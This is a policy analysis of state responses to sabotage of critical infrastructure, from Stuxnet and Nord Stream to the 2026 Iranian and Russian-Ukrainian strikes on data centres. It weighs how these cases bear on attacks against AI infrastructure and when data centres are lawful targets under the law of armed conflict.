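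Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The press account describes a similar loss some months later, a few weeks after the malware became public, so outsiders disagree about when the worst damage happened. This model of centrifuge often broke without sabotage, and the plant's engineers could easily have blamed poor manufacturing. An AI developer whose training run went badly would also have difficulty telling sabotage from ordinary failure.

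Iran's leaders said little. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that enemies had caused problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, describes this as playing down the damage. Ali Akbar Salehi, head of Iran's nuclear agency, said "Westerners" had sent a virus, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*. The detailed account naming the United States and Israel as the attackers did not appear until 2012, and neither government has officially confirmed it.

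Lawyers took a firmer view of Stuxnet than Iran did. Michael Schmitt, who led the Tallinn Manual's group of experts, told The Washington Times (2013) that they agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force, because it destroyed equipment, but disagreed about whether the damage was severe enough for an armed attack. Under the Nicaragua judgment, Iran had a right to use force in self-defence only if Stuxnet was an armed attack. Under the US government's own broader standard, Iran might have had a right to strike back at the United States even if it was not.

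Iran repaired the plant that Stuxnet had damaged. The sabotage slowed the nuclear programme but did not stop Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium, according to a think-tank study reported in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Iran also seems to have responded with cyberattacks. Hackers linked to it disrupted the websites of American banks between 2011 and 2013, and a leaked US National Security Agency document described those attacks as retaliation for Western action against the nuclear programme. The attacks did far less physical harm than Stuxnet, and Iran never admitted to them.

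### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders remotely cut the power at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. The attacks began within 30 minutes of each other and affected about 225,000 customers, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The intruders also erased data from computers and disabled substation equipment, apparently to slow the repairs. Power returned within hours, but the companies were still operating under constraints when American investigators published their findings.

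A second attack, just before midnight on 17 December 2016, shut down one substation near Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of the power it was using at that time of night, for just over an hour, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. Lincoln Daily News' *Ukraine's power outage was a cyber attack* reports that a researcher who helped with the investigation said the attackers had tried to do more and failed. A government that judged the attack only by its effects would therefore have rated it milder than the attackers intended.

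How long attribution took depends on which agency's statement is used. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for the first attack within about a week, according to Fortune's *Ukraine Utility Cyber Attack Wider Than First Reported* (2016). The energy ministry said that the hackers had used a Russian internet provider but did not hold the Russian government responsible, according to International Business Times UK's *Ukraine power outages caused by cyberattacks affected 225,000 customers, says US*. The US Department of Justice charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks in October 2020, almost five years after the first, so an ally that wanted American confirmation before helping Ukraine to retaliate would have waited a long time.

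Ukraine's President Petro Poroshenko used stronger language than Iran had. He said in December 2016 that Russian security services were "waging a cyberwar", according to RFE/RL's *Poroshenko*, and warned that further "terrorism and sabotage" against critical infrastructure was possible. But he did not announce a military response to the blackouts. Ukraine asked for foreign help with the investigation and repaired its systems, and it is not known to have attacked Russia's grid in return.

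Ukraine's response is weak evidence of restraint. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the east since 2014, so it did not need a new legal ground for self-defence, and it was much weaker than Russia. An hour without electricity was also minor compared with a war that had already killed thousands of people.

### The Nord Stream explosions

The attack on the Nord Stream pipelines crossed what strategists consider the clearest threshold, the first use of explosives. On 26 September 2022, blasts near the Danish island of Bornholm ruptured Nord Stream 1, once Russia's main gas route to Germany, and damaged the newer Nord Stream 2. The attackers allegedly used at least four bombs of 14 to 27 kilograms each, at a depth of 70 to 80 metres, according to ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial* (2026).

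The immediate loss from the Nord Stream explosions was limited because Russia had stopped sending gas through Nord Stream 1 the month before, and Nord Stream 2 had never entered service. It was also hard to say who the victim was, since a Russian state company owned most of the pipelines, Germany was the customer, and the bombs went off in international waters off Denmark and Sweden. An attack on an American data centre in the Gulf that served customers in Europe would raise similar questions.

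Three days after the Nord Stream pipeline explosions of September 2022, NATO's members called them sabotage and promised a united response to any deliberate attack on their critical infrastructure, but blamed nobody. Putin accused the "Anglo-Saxons" and called the explosions international terrorism. Denmark and Sweden closed their investigations in February 2024 without publicly naming a culprit. German investigators continued and came to suspect a group of Ukrainians.

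Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian army officer, went on trial in Hamburg on 14 October 2026, four years after the attack on the Nord Stream pipelines. Prosecutors accuse him of leading a team of divers, an explosives expert and a boat captain, according to *Ukraine ex-military officer stands trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (2026). The charges include causing an explosion and being an accomplice to war crimes by attacking civilian infrastructure. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy denies that Ukraine was involved.

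The defence disputes how the act should be classified as well as the facts. Kuznietsov's lawyers say Russia used the pipelines as a "weapon" to put political and economic pressure on others (*Trial defence says Russia used Nord Stream pipelines as 'weapon'*, 2026) and that blowing them up may not have been a crime (The Irish Times, *Nord Stream pipeline sabotage may not have been a crime*, 2026). If the court accepted an argument like this, a saboteur could more easily argue that a commercial data centre was a fair target because its owner's government used it to put pressure on other countries.

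The long uncertainty about who sabotaged the Nord Stream pipelines probably helped to keep the peace. In the autumn of 2022 many people in Europe suspected Russia, and a confident accusation then would have pressured NATO to act. By the time the evidence pointed to Ukrainians, Germany had spent years arming Ukraine against Russia and had strong reasons to leave the case to the courts. Germany still supports Ukraine, although Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia's invasion* (2026) suggests that the trial could test that support.

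### Volt Typhoon

In the fourth case, a Chinese state hacking group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon has broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies but has not damaged anything. Some of the targets are on Guam, a US territory in the Pacific with large military bases. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021. Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four close allies named the group publicly about two years later, on 24 May 2023. The delay may have been longer, because American agencies later found signs that the hackers had been inside some networks for at least five years.

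Hackers planning to steal secrets and hackers planning sabotage both start by breaking into a network and staying hidden, so American officials had to infer the purpose of Chinese state-sponsored hackers from what they did next. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint warning from CISA and other agencies in February 2024, reports that the hackers did little once inside except explore and renew their stolen passwords. They also chose targets that made little sense for ordinary spying. The agencies concluded with high confidence that China was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a future crisis or war.

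Some of this access could be used directly against AI. According to the warning, the hackers could interfere with the cooling of server rooms, as well as with energy and water controls. An AI company that found an intruder in its network could look for the same clues. Going straight for the model weights would suggest espionage, while spending two years near the cooling controls without copying anything would suggest preparation for sabotage. An intruder could intend both, though, and a company that ejected the hackers at once might never learn their purpose.

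Not everyone accepts that the Chinese hacking was preparation for sabotage. The economist Stephen Roach (Roach 2024) stressed that FBI director Christopher Wray had warned only of what China might do if it decided to strike, which Roach considered different from Russia massing troops on Ukraine's border before the 2022 invasion. Wray himself said the intent was difficult to determine, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Says Chinese Hackers Preparing to Attack US Infrastructure* (2024). Bamber and Shelley list the incident partly as data theft and call it a long-running espionage campaign, though they also report the view that it was preparation for sabotage.

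China at first said that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group. At a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials made remarks that most of the American delegation took as a tacit admission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The officials linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan, and the Americans concluded that China wanted to scare the United States away from a war over the island. If so, the hidden access could serve as a threat only after the Americans had found it.

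The two governments also discussed Salt Typhoon, another Chinese campaign, which had captured the calls and text messages of senior American officials. Washington regarded Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation but saw Salt Typhoon as similar to its own spying, according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*. Salt Typhoon had probably taken far more valuable information, but Volt Typhoon was worse because of the damage it might do later.

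The American response has been mild compared with the warnings. The government published what it knew, helped victims remove the hackers, and in early 2024 disrupted a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide its activity. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group then relied more heavily on hijacked devices it could swap within two minutes, and that hundreds of organisations have been warned that it had targeted them. In December 2025 the White House backed away from sanctions on China's spy agency over a major hacking campaign, reportedly to protect a trade truce, according to Just Security's *America's Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security*.

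### The pattern of responses

| Case | Avoided the words "armed attack"? | Replied in kind? | Did deniability help both sides step back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Yes, Iran spoke of a virus | Probably, with deniable cyberattacks | Probably, as Iran could play down the damage |
| Ukraine's grid | Yes, but Ukraine spoke of "cyberwar" | Not as far as is known | Very little, as the two sides were already fighting |
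| Nord Stream | Yes, NATO spoke of "sabotage" | Not as far as is known | Yes, as years passed before anyone faced trial |
| Volt Typhoon | Yes, US agencies spoke of preparing for attacks | Not publicly | Partly, as China could send its message in private |

The second column covers only the victims' main public statements, since someone in each government may have used stronger words. None of the victims is known to have answered with open military force. In all four cases, nobody is known to have died, and the victims could recover from the damage or, for Nord Stream, do without the pipelines. This explains their restraint better than the firebreak between hacking and bombing, which could account for only three of the cases because Nord Stream involved bombs.

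Deniability mattered less consistently. It helped most when the victim preferred to delay finding out who was responsible, as Germany may have. Ukraine did not want to delay, and its security service accused Russia within days. A denial also only has to hold up during the crisis, so the US charges in 2020 did not make Moscow's earlier denials useless.

Restraint kept these incidents from becoming wars, but it did not stop the sabotage. Ukraine suffered a second blackout within a year of the first. American efforts to deter China's cyberattacks have not changed its behaviour, according to *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi. *The Attribution Dividend*, from the German research institute SWP, adds that wider conflicts with the main attackers have largely used up the available sanctions. CSIS's *Enter Europe's Cyber Deterrence* notes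 that some analysts believe timid Western responses encouraged Putin to invade Ukraine in 2022. That is difficult to test, because Putin had many other reasons to invade. But a government that knew this history might decide to respond harshly to the first attack on its AI infrastructure to prevent a second.

### When the target is AI

None of these four cases involved AI infrastructure. The best-known shutdown of chip fabs by malware was an accident. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry, malware that the American and British governments had blamed on North Korea, spread through TSMC's factories and halted production at several of them for a few days. TSMC said that its staff had failed to scan a new machine for viruses before connecting it, and nobody treated the shutdown as a North Korean attack. In a crisis, with a more hostile suspect, the same shutdown could easily have looked like sabotage.

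A more serious objection to using these cases to predict how a state would respond to an attack on its AI is that none of the victims believed its loss would decide the balance of power. Iran lost roughly one in nine of its centrifuges and could replace them. Ukraine lost a few hours of electricity, and Germany lost pipelines that were carrying no gas. A government that expected advanced AI to give one country lasting dominance might see a six-month delay as a permanent defeat. It could not wait four years for a trial, or even a few months for a careful investigation, if it thought the race would be over by then.

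Iran offers a partial test of this objection, because its leaders valued the nuclear programme enough to endure years of sanctions for it. In April 2021 a blackout hit Natanz. Zetter reports in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that Albright suspected it had also cut the backup power and so destroyed centrifuges, which have to slow down gradually. Iran blamed Israel, called the act "nuclear terrorism" and promised revenge. Its most important response came within days, when it began enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than before. Iraq had also pushed its programme forward after Osirak, though in secret. A state that lost a training run might likewise spend more on the next one and hide it better, which would defeat the purpose of the sabotage.

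Iran put up with covert damage to its Natanz plant for 15 years without going to war over it. When Israel openly bombed Natanz and other sites in June 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel the same day. The comparison is imperfect, since Israel also killed senior Iranian commanders and attacked military bases, but the value of the target alone does not explain why Iran fired the missiles.

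The record of restraint also leaves out incidents that led to war, because historians remember those as the start of the war rather than as sabotage. In September 1931, Japanese officers set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in north-east China, and blamed Chinese troops. The damage was so slight that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards, but the Japanese army used the explosion as a pretext to conquer Manchuria. Unlike the Japanese officers, the victims in the four modern cases mostly wanted to avoid war.

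A government whose AI project suffered limited, covert sabotage would therefore most likely repair the damage, tighten security and perhaps reply with a deniable cyberattack. This prediction would be less reliable if the government believed AI would decide the balance of power, especially if it also thought it had no time to rebuild. None of the modern victims was in that position. Iran came closest, but it always had time to install more centrifuges.

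## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026

The first known air strikes on commercial data centres came on the second day of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That same day, Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, which host American forces. Before sunrise on 1 March, according to RUSI, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. In Bahrain, a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site.

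More strikes on data centres followed on both sides, though the evidence for some of them is thin.

| Date | Data centre | Attacker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain | Iran | Amazon confirmed the damage, and Iran claimed the strikes |
| 5 March | At least two sites in Tehran | United States and Israel | Reports by lawyers and civil society groups |
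| 11 March | Bank Sepah, Tehran | Apparently the United States or Israel | Press reports and Iranian protests |
| 1 April | A telecoms site in Bahrain that hosts Amazon equipment | Iran | Iran claimed it, and Amazon's Bahrain service went fully offline that month |
| 2 April | Oracle, Dubai | Iran, by its own account | Oracle and the local authorities denied it |
| 18 to 24 July | Two sites in Bahrain | Iran | Satellite images showed damage |

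### What the March strikes destroyed

Amazon first said only that "objects" had hit a data centre in the UAE and caused a fire, without mentioning Iran, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. By late on 2 March, the company said drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and another had landed near its Bahrain site, Fortune (2026) reported. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage.

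AWS divides each of its regions into separate groups of buildings, called "availability zones", so that a single accident cannot stop the whole service. This protection failed when the drones disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) lists three large Emirati banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem among the customers that reported outages. Some affected businesses had hardly any presence in the Middle East and had not known that their computing ran there.

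The full loss took six months to establish. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore any data held only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that most customers had moved by then, using backups where they had them. Abuwasel points out that Gulf governments require certain public data to stay inside their borders, so some customers may have had to keep their backups in the same country as the originals, within range of the same drones.

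The delay matters for classification because both the peacetime tests for force and the public's reaction depend on how much harm an attack does. In March, CSIS could reasonably call the damage moderate. A government choosing its response that week would not have known that some of the data was permanently lost.

Amazon probably can't get compensation from Iran. Abuwasel cites a case from the Spanish-American War of 1898, when the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables. In 1923 a tribunal refused the company compensation because cutting the cables was a legitimate act of war and the company's contracts with Spain obliged it to carry official messages. The precedent would help Iran less if its strikes were unlawful. Ordinary insurance may not cover the damage either, since many policies exclude acts of war, so a company could be better off if its government called an attack a crime.

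### Later strikes and threats

On 11 March a missile hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank that pays Iran's soldiers. The bank was processing their salaries at the time, according to a report cited by The Jerusalem Post. Within hours, Iran's military command said it would treat banks linked to the United States and Israel as targets. At about the same time Tasnim, an Iranian news agency, published a list of around 30 sites connected to American technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

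Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which carried out the attacks on Amazon, repeated its threat against American technology companies on 31 March. The next day a strike hit a site in Bahrain run by the telecoms company Batelco, which hosts AWS equipment. On 2 April the IRGC also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026). Oracle and the local authorities denied it, as Statement's *Middle East* reports, and Microsoft had earlier denied a similar claim about its own sites. Iran had reason to exaggerate its reach and the companies had reason to play down any damage, so neither side's statements are strong evidence without independent images.

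On 3 April the IRGC threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American partners. Its planned capacity is five gigawatts, about five times that of the largest AI data centre operating today. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that the threat should be taken seriously because the IRGC had already bombed commercial data centres. A ceasefire came five days after the threat.

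The United States and Iran signed a further agreement in June, but it soon collapsed, and they resumed strikes on each other in July. On 21 July the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's data centre in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Iranian state media presented this as a reply to an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026).

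Amazon, Bahrain and the United States did not at first confirm the July attack, BTW Media reported, and Amazon's status page showed no new disruption because the cloud region was already offline. Satellite images later supported at least part of the claim of an attack. ICT Business describes damage at two sites, in Askar and Zallaq, and cites a conflict-monitoring group that recorded strikes on 18, 21 and 24 July.

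Iran renewed its threats in October. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, named "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" as targets if intense fighting returned, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Later that month, officials said Iran had detailed plans to attack undersea internet cables and that there would be "no more red lines" if Iran were attacked again, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026).

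The threats and strikes seem to have affected investment. The Stargate UAE plan was reportedly under review by October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The UAE has also considered putting data centres underground despite the cost and delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

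### How each side described the strikes

Iran said the Amazon sites served the American military. In March, Iranian media reported that the IRGC had attacked "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). They also pointed out that the US military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that Claude runs on Amazon's cloud. By July the IRGC was more definite, calling the Bahrain site the "digital eye" of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region (The New Arab, 2026, *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran*).

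RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew in March whether any military used the buildings, and thinks the strikes were mostly a message to everyone who supports American military power. The strikes also hurt the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, and disrupted daily life enough to make the war feel close. Shaimaa Al-Mursi, an Iran specialist quoted by The New Arab, adds that Tehran hoped the technology companies would press Washington to keep their Gulf sites out of military work. If she is right, Iran wanted civilian and military computing kept separate, as many lawyers recommend.

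The Gulf states objected to Iran's campaign as a whole. The countries Iran attacked called it a violation of their sovereignty, said they had taken no part in the attack on Iran, and claimed a right to defend themselves. That right depends on an armed attack, so they had in effect already placed the campaign in the UN Charter's gravest legal category and did not need to classify the data centre strikes separately. By 10 May the UAE alone had intercepted more than 2,200 drones and 550 ballistic missiles, and Iranian weapons had also hit airports, hotels and homes.

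Neither the US government nor any UN body appears to have publicly classified the data centre strikes as a distinct kind of attack. Amazon, too, attributed the disruption in Bahrain to "the ongoing conflict".

Iranian officials used much stronger language when a missile hit Bank Sepah. w.media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* reported that a military spokesman called the strike "illegitimate and uncommon", though Iran had bombed Amazon's data centres ten days earlier. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote that Iran's "national infrastructure is under attack" and described the building as a bank branch full of employees, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran vows revenge for Israeli strike on national bank* (2026). Press reports from outside Iran described it as a data centre that handled military pay. Both descriptions could be accurate, but the second makes the strike look more lawful.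 Iran had relied on the same ambiguity when it stressed the possible military uses of Amazon's buildings for the Pentagon and ignored their services to banks and taxi passengers.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

When two states are at war, the law of armed conflict governs what each may attack. It applies equally to the aggressor and the victim, so being attacked first gives Iran no wider choice of targets. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that every object is either a military objective, which an enemy may attack, or a civilian object, which it may not. The standard definition of a military objective comes from the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and as customary law it also binds states outside the protocol, including Iran, Israel and the United States.

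An object is a military objective only if it passes both parts of a test:

1. It makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

For most data centres, the first part of the test depends on use (what the building does now) and purpose (what the armed forces are going to do with it). A military contract is not enough, because the particular building has to serve the military. Amazon is one of the companies that supply the Pentagon's cloud, but that does not make every Amazon building a target. The contribution need not be large. Storing intelligence, planning operations or running military AI would count, but holding personnel files for civilian park rangers would not.

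Past military use doesn't make a data centre a lawful target either. Suppose a data centre trained a targeting model in January, a war began in March, and other sites now run the model. The enemy could not lawfully bomb the first site for having trained the model, but it could if the site was still updating it. To lawfully bomb a campus training a general-purpose commercial model, an attacker would need good evidence that the armed forces were using the campus or were going to.

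The advantage in the second part must be real, not just possible. This is harder to show when a military keeps copies of its data elsewhere, because it then loses little if one data centre is destroyed. Just Security argues that such a strike would usually still bring a definite advantage, but a small one, which the attacker must then weigh against harm to civilians.

Under the prevailing legal view, an attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian should presume that it is. The law also requires an attacker to find out what a building does before bombing it, so Iran's stated reason for the March strikes is a poor one.

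Little public evidence suggests that the data centres were lawful military targets. US rules generally require cloud contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on American military premises unless an official approves an exception. The argument that the military might have run AI in the Gulf is stronger, because sending data to a distant continent and back takes time that commanders may not have during an operation. But nobody has shown publicly that any armed forces used these buildings. If none did, and none was almost certain to, the strikes broke the ban on attacking civilian objects. Iran could have had secret intelligence to the contrary, though the IRGC's explanation suggests that it did not.

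Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since the spring, so it is hard to see what definite advantage Iran could gain by hitting it again in July. Iran might argue that Amazon was about to repair the equipment for military use, or that other tenants were still using the buildings, but it would need evidence for either claim.

The strike on Bank Sepah is harder to judge. Handling soldiers' pay clearly connects the bank to the armed forces, but delaying that pay doesn't stop missile launches. The United States has long held that it may attack facilities that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that pay for it, while many other governments and lawyers want a more direct link to the fighting. The strike is therefore easier to defend under the American view.

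### Civilian servers in the same building

If American forces had been analysing drone video in one of the UAE data centres, alongside servers for banks and a hospital, the entire building would have been a military objective, according to Just Security. Iran would still have had to ensure that the expected harm to civilians and their property was not excessive compared with the expected military advantage (the proportionality rule), and to take all feasible steps to reduce that harm (the rule on precautions).

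Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the civilian servers inside the building count as civilian property under these rules. The United States and Israel say they do not, because an attacker cannot divide the building into separate targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross says they do, and on its view Iran would have had to weigh the loss of the bank's and the hospital's servers and consider whether it could disable the military ones with a cyberattack.

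Harm outside the building can count on both views if the attacker could have foreseen it and it leads to death, injury or physical damage. If patients died because a hospital lost their records, their deaths could count, but customers being unable to check their bank balances would not. Lawyers have not settled whether losing a digital service counts when nobody suffers physical harm. They also have not settled whether data is itself a protected object. If it is, the data that AWS could not recover was damaged civilian property. Its loss would still not prove that the strikes were disproportionate, because proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand.

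If an army and a local bank can each move their cloud computing to another country in minutes, a strike on a data centre brings less military advantage and does less harm to civilians. But laws that keep public data in the country might prevent some civilian users from moving while leaving a foreign army free to do so. In the Gulf, a strike could therefore do more lasting harm to a ministry's archive than to the American operation it was meant to stop.

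Moffet and Travers (2026) conclude in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, an article on the law blog Opinio Juris, that the Iranian strikes were likely war crimes and that attacks on data centres are generally prohibited. But Just Security declines to give a final verdict because so little is known about what Iran believed and what the buildings were used for. Neither sees public evidence of military use, so they disagree about the March strikes mostly over how confident an outsider can be.

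The two analyses differ more over buildings with both military and civilian uses. Moffet and Travers argue that even if American and Israeli forces had used the data centres, an attack might have been indiscriminate because a bomb can't hit only the military servers. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker can't direct it at a specific military objective. Just Security would treat the whole building as the objective and ask whether the civilian harm was excessive. Under that test, some strikes on shared data centres would be lawful.

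Just Security's position seems closer to how governments read the law. Moffet and Travers rely partly on a Tallinn Manual rule about cyberattacks, in which a hacker may be able to target a single server. It's less clear that the rule carries over to drone strikes, which can't be that selective. Their argument is stronger on proportionality. They point out that a data centre may support water, electricity and transport systems as well as hospitals, and that damage to it can cut off aid agencies when people most need them. A commander who could not find out which services depended on the building would have trouble showing that he had weighed the harm properly.

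Moffet and Travers say there is too little information to judge the strikes on the Tehran data centres, though they warn that such strikes risk being indiscriminate. SMEX, a Beirut-based digital rights organisation, says one of the sites was reportedly linked to the IRGC. Such a link would make that site easier to justify as a target than an ordinary commercial cloud, if its servers did military work.

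The defending state must also do what it feasibly can to protect its own civilians from attacks. Both analyses recommend that armed forces keep their computing separate from civilian services. South Korea gave its military a dedicated data centre, and when North Korea attacked that centre in 2017, civilian data was unaffected. Israel argues that it cannot get the same capabilities without the big commercial clouds. Moffet and Travers compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential district. SMEX goes further and wants data centres to be off limits altogether, which is more a proposal for changing the law than a description of it.

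Housing military and civilian computing in separate data centres would make each building's status clearer, but it would also give an enemy a purely military target with fewer civilians to consider. Armed forces may therefore prefer to keep sharing data centres with civilians, even though the law forbids using civilians as a shield.

### Part of a war or a new step

Hendrycks and colleagues designed their escalation ladder for a dispute over AI that might grow into a wider war. But in the Gulf, the United States and Israel were already exchanging strikes with Iran before anyone hit a data centre. All three had already crossed the threshold for physical force, so the strikes on Amazon's sites looked like an addition to the target list.

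The best evidence that anyone saw attacks on data centres as a separate step in escalation is the bombing of the two Tehran data centres on 5 March, which Moffet and Travers describe as a response to the strikes on Amazon. If the United States and Israel were retaliating in kind, they must have thought of data centres as a separate category of target. The timing fits, but their forces were striking targets all over Iran that week and could have chosen these for other reasons, particularly the site with reported links to the IRGC. SMEX mentions the bombing without calling it a response.

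Iranian statements describe steps more explicitly. Tasnim wrote that Iran's list of legitimate targets was growing as the conflict became an "infrastructure war", and after the Bank Sepah strike the military spokesman said that the enemy had forced Iran's hand. But neither singled out data centres, since Tasnim's list covered technology companies' offices as well as their infrastructure, and the spokesman was talking about banks and economic centres. When an alleged strike damaged the unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin, Iran responded by firing at a different kind of target, a data centre that was already out of service. Perhaps Tehran considered the two comparable. It may also have wanted to hit a conspicuous American target without causing much new harm, so that the response would be limited.

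Rezaei's October warning is harder to interpret because he threatened something Iran had already done several times. He most likely meant a larger campaign that would also target undersea cables and new AI sites. Such a threat is weaker than one against an untouched target, since Washington had already seen the results of Iran's earlier strikes.

The strikes removed one possible limit. Until March, a government could have assumed that commercial data centres were off limits in war, if only because nobody was known to have bombed one. American ownership and civilian customers did not protect Amazon's buildings. Tacit limits, as Schelling described them, last only while each side expects the other to respect them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, expects such attacks to become more common as AI grows in importance.

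The strikes provide much less evidence about how governments would respond to an attack in peacetime. The United States was already bombing Iran, so it never had to decide whether a drone strike on an American company's data centre justified going to war. Missiles were also falling on cities in the UAE and Bahrain, so neither government had to judge whether damage to a few buildings amounted to an armed attack. A government that lost a data centre in peacetime would have to make both judgements based on that attack alone.

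The sites were also ordinary commercial cloud data centres. Abuwasel notes that Amazon's shares rose by about 3% after the attack. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the company has committed $220 billion to capital spending this year. Nobody had reason to think that the United States would lose its lead in AI because of the damage to these sites. A strike that destroyed a rival's most advanced training campus would raise that fear, so the mild reaction to the Gulf strikes can't be used to predict how a government would respond.

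Stargate UAE would have been a closer test because of its size and its importance to American AI companies, but Iran is not known to have attacked it. Tehran may have seen the campus as riskier to attack than Amazon's sites, but there are other possible explanations. The ceasefire began only five days after the threat, and the half-built campus offered less to destroy.

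## The Russian and Ukrainian strikes on data centres in 2026

Russia and Ukraine began hitting each other's data centres in the autumn of 2026, more than four years after Russia's full-scale invasion. Because both sides struck repeatedly and discussed the strikes publicly, their exchange provides better evidence than the Gulf strikes of how one attack on a data centre leads to another.

### Three weeks of strikes

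Russia's campaign began before Ukraine's. NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) noticed an increase in Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres and telecoms sites from mid-September. ISW thought that after setbacks on the battlefield the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms", in this case damage to Ukraine's economy. The table lists the best-documented strikes on each side.

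| Date | Attacker | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damaged, but services ran from backup sites |
| 26 September | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shut down, interrupting several television channels |
| Announced 27 September | Russia | Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, Kyiv | Russia said it had disrupted military internet services |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Caught fire and shut down completely |
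| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Lost several modules |
| 10 October | Russia | Tenet, Odesa, and a UkrSibbank facility, Kyiv | Extent of damage unclear |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Shut down completely |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Damage to an unfinished building |

The list of Russian strikes is incomplete. By 8 October, Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). Some were small, such as the Datagroup and Cosmonova sites, which were in Kyiv office buildings, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

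Russia's Defence Ministry said that the Omega Telecom and Kyivstar sites gave the Ukrainian armed forces high-speed internet, and that the strikes had forced soldiers into a "digital detox" (Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026)). It then posted a picture with the same phrase on a messaging app, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The ministry probably would not have joked about the strikes if it had thought they crossed a dangerous threshold.

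Eleven days after that announcement, Ukraine replied by hitting a much larger target, a data centre at Sasovo in the Ryazan region owned by Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. The site held two of Yandex's three supercomputers. President Zelenskyy said the Russians had been hitting Ukrainian data centres and still were. "We hit back," he added, and declined to give details. Ukrainian drones reached Yandex's sites in Kaluga and Vladimir over the next three nights.

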